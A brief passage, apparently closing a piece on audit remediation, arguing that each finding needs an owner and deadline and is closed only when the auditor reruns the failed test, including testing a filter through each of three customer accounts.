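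Each finding needs an owner and a deadline. It should be closed only when the auditor reruns the test that the company failed and the company passes. For the three customers, that means testing the filter through each account. A memo from the sales department promising to be more careful would not be enough.
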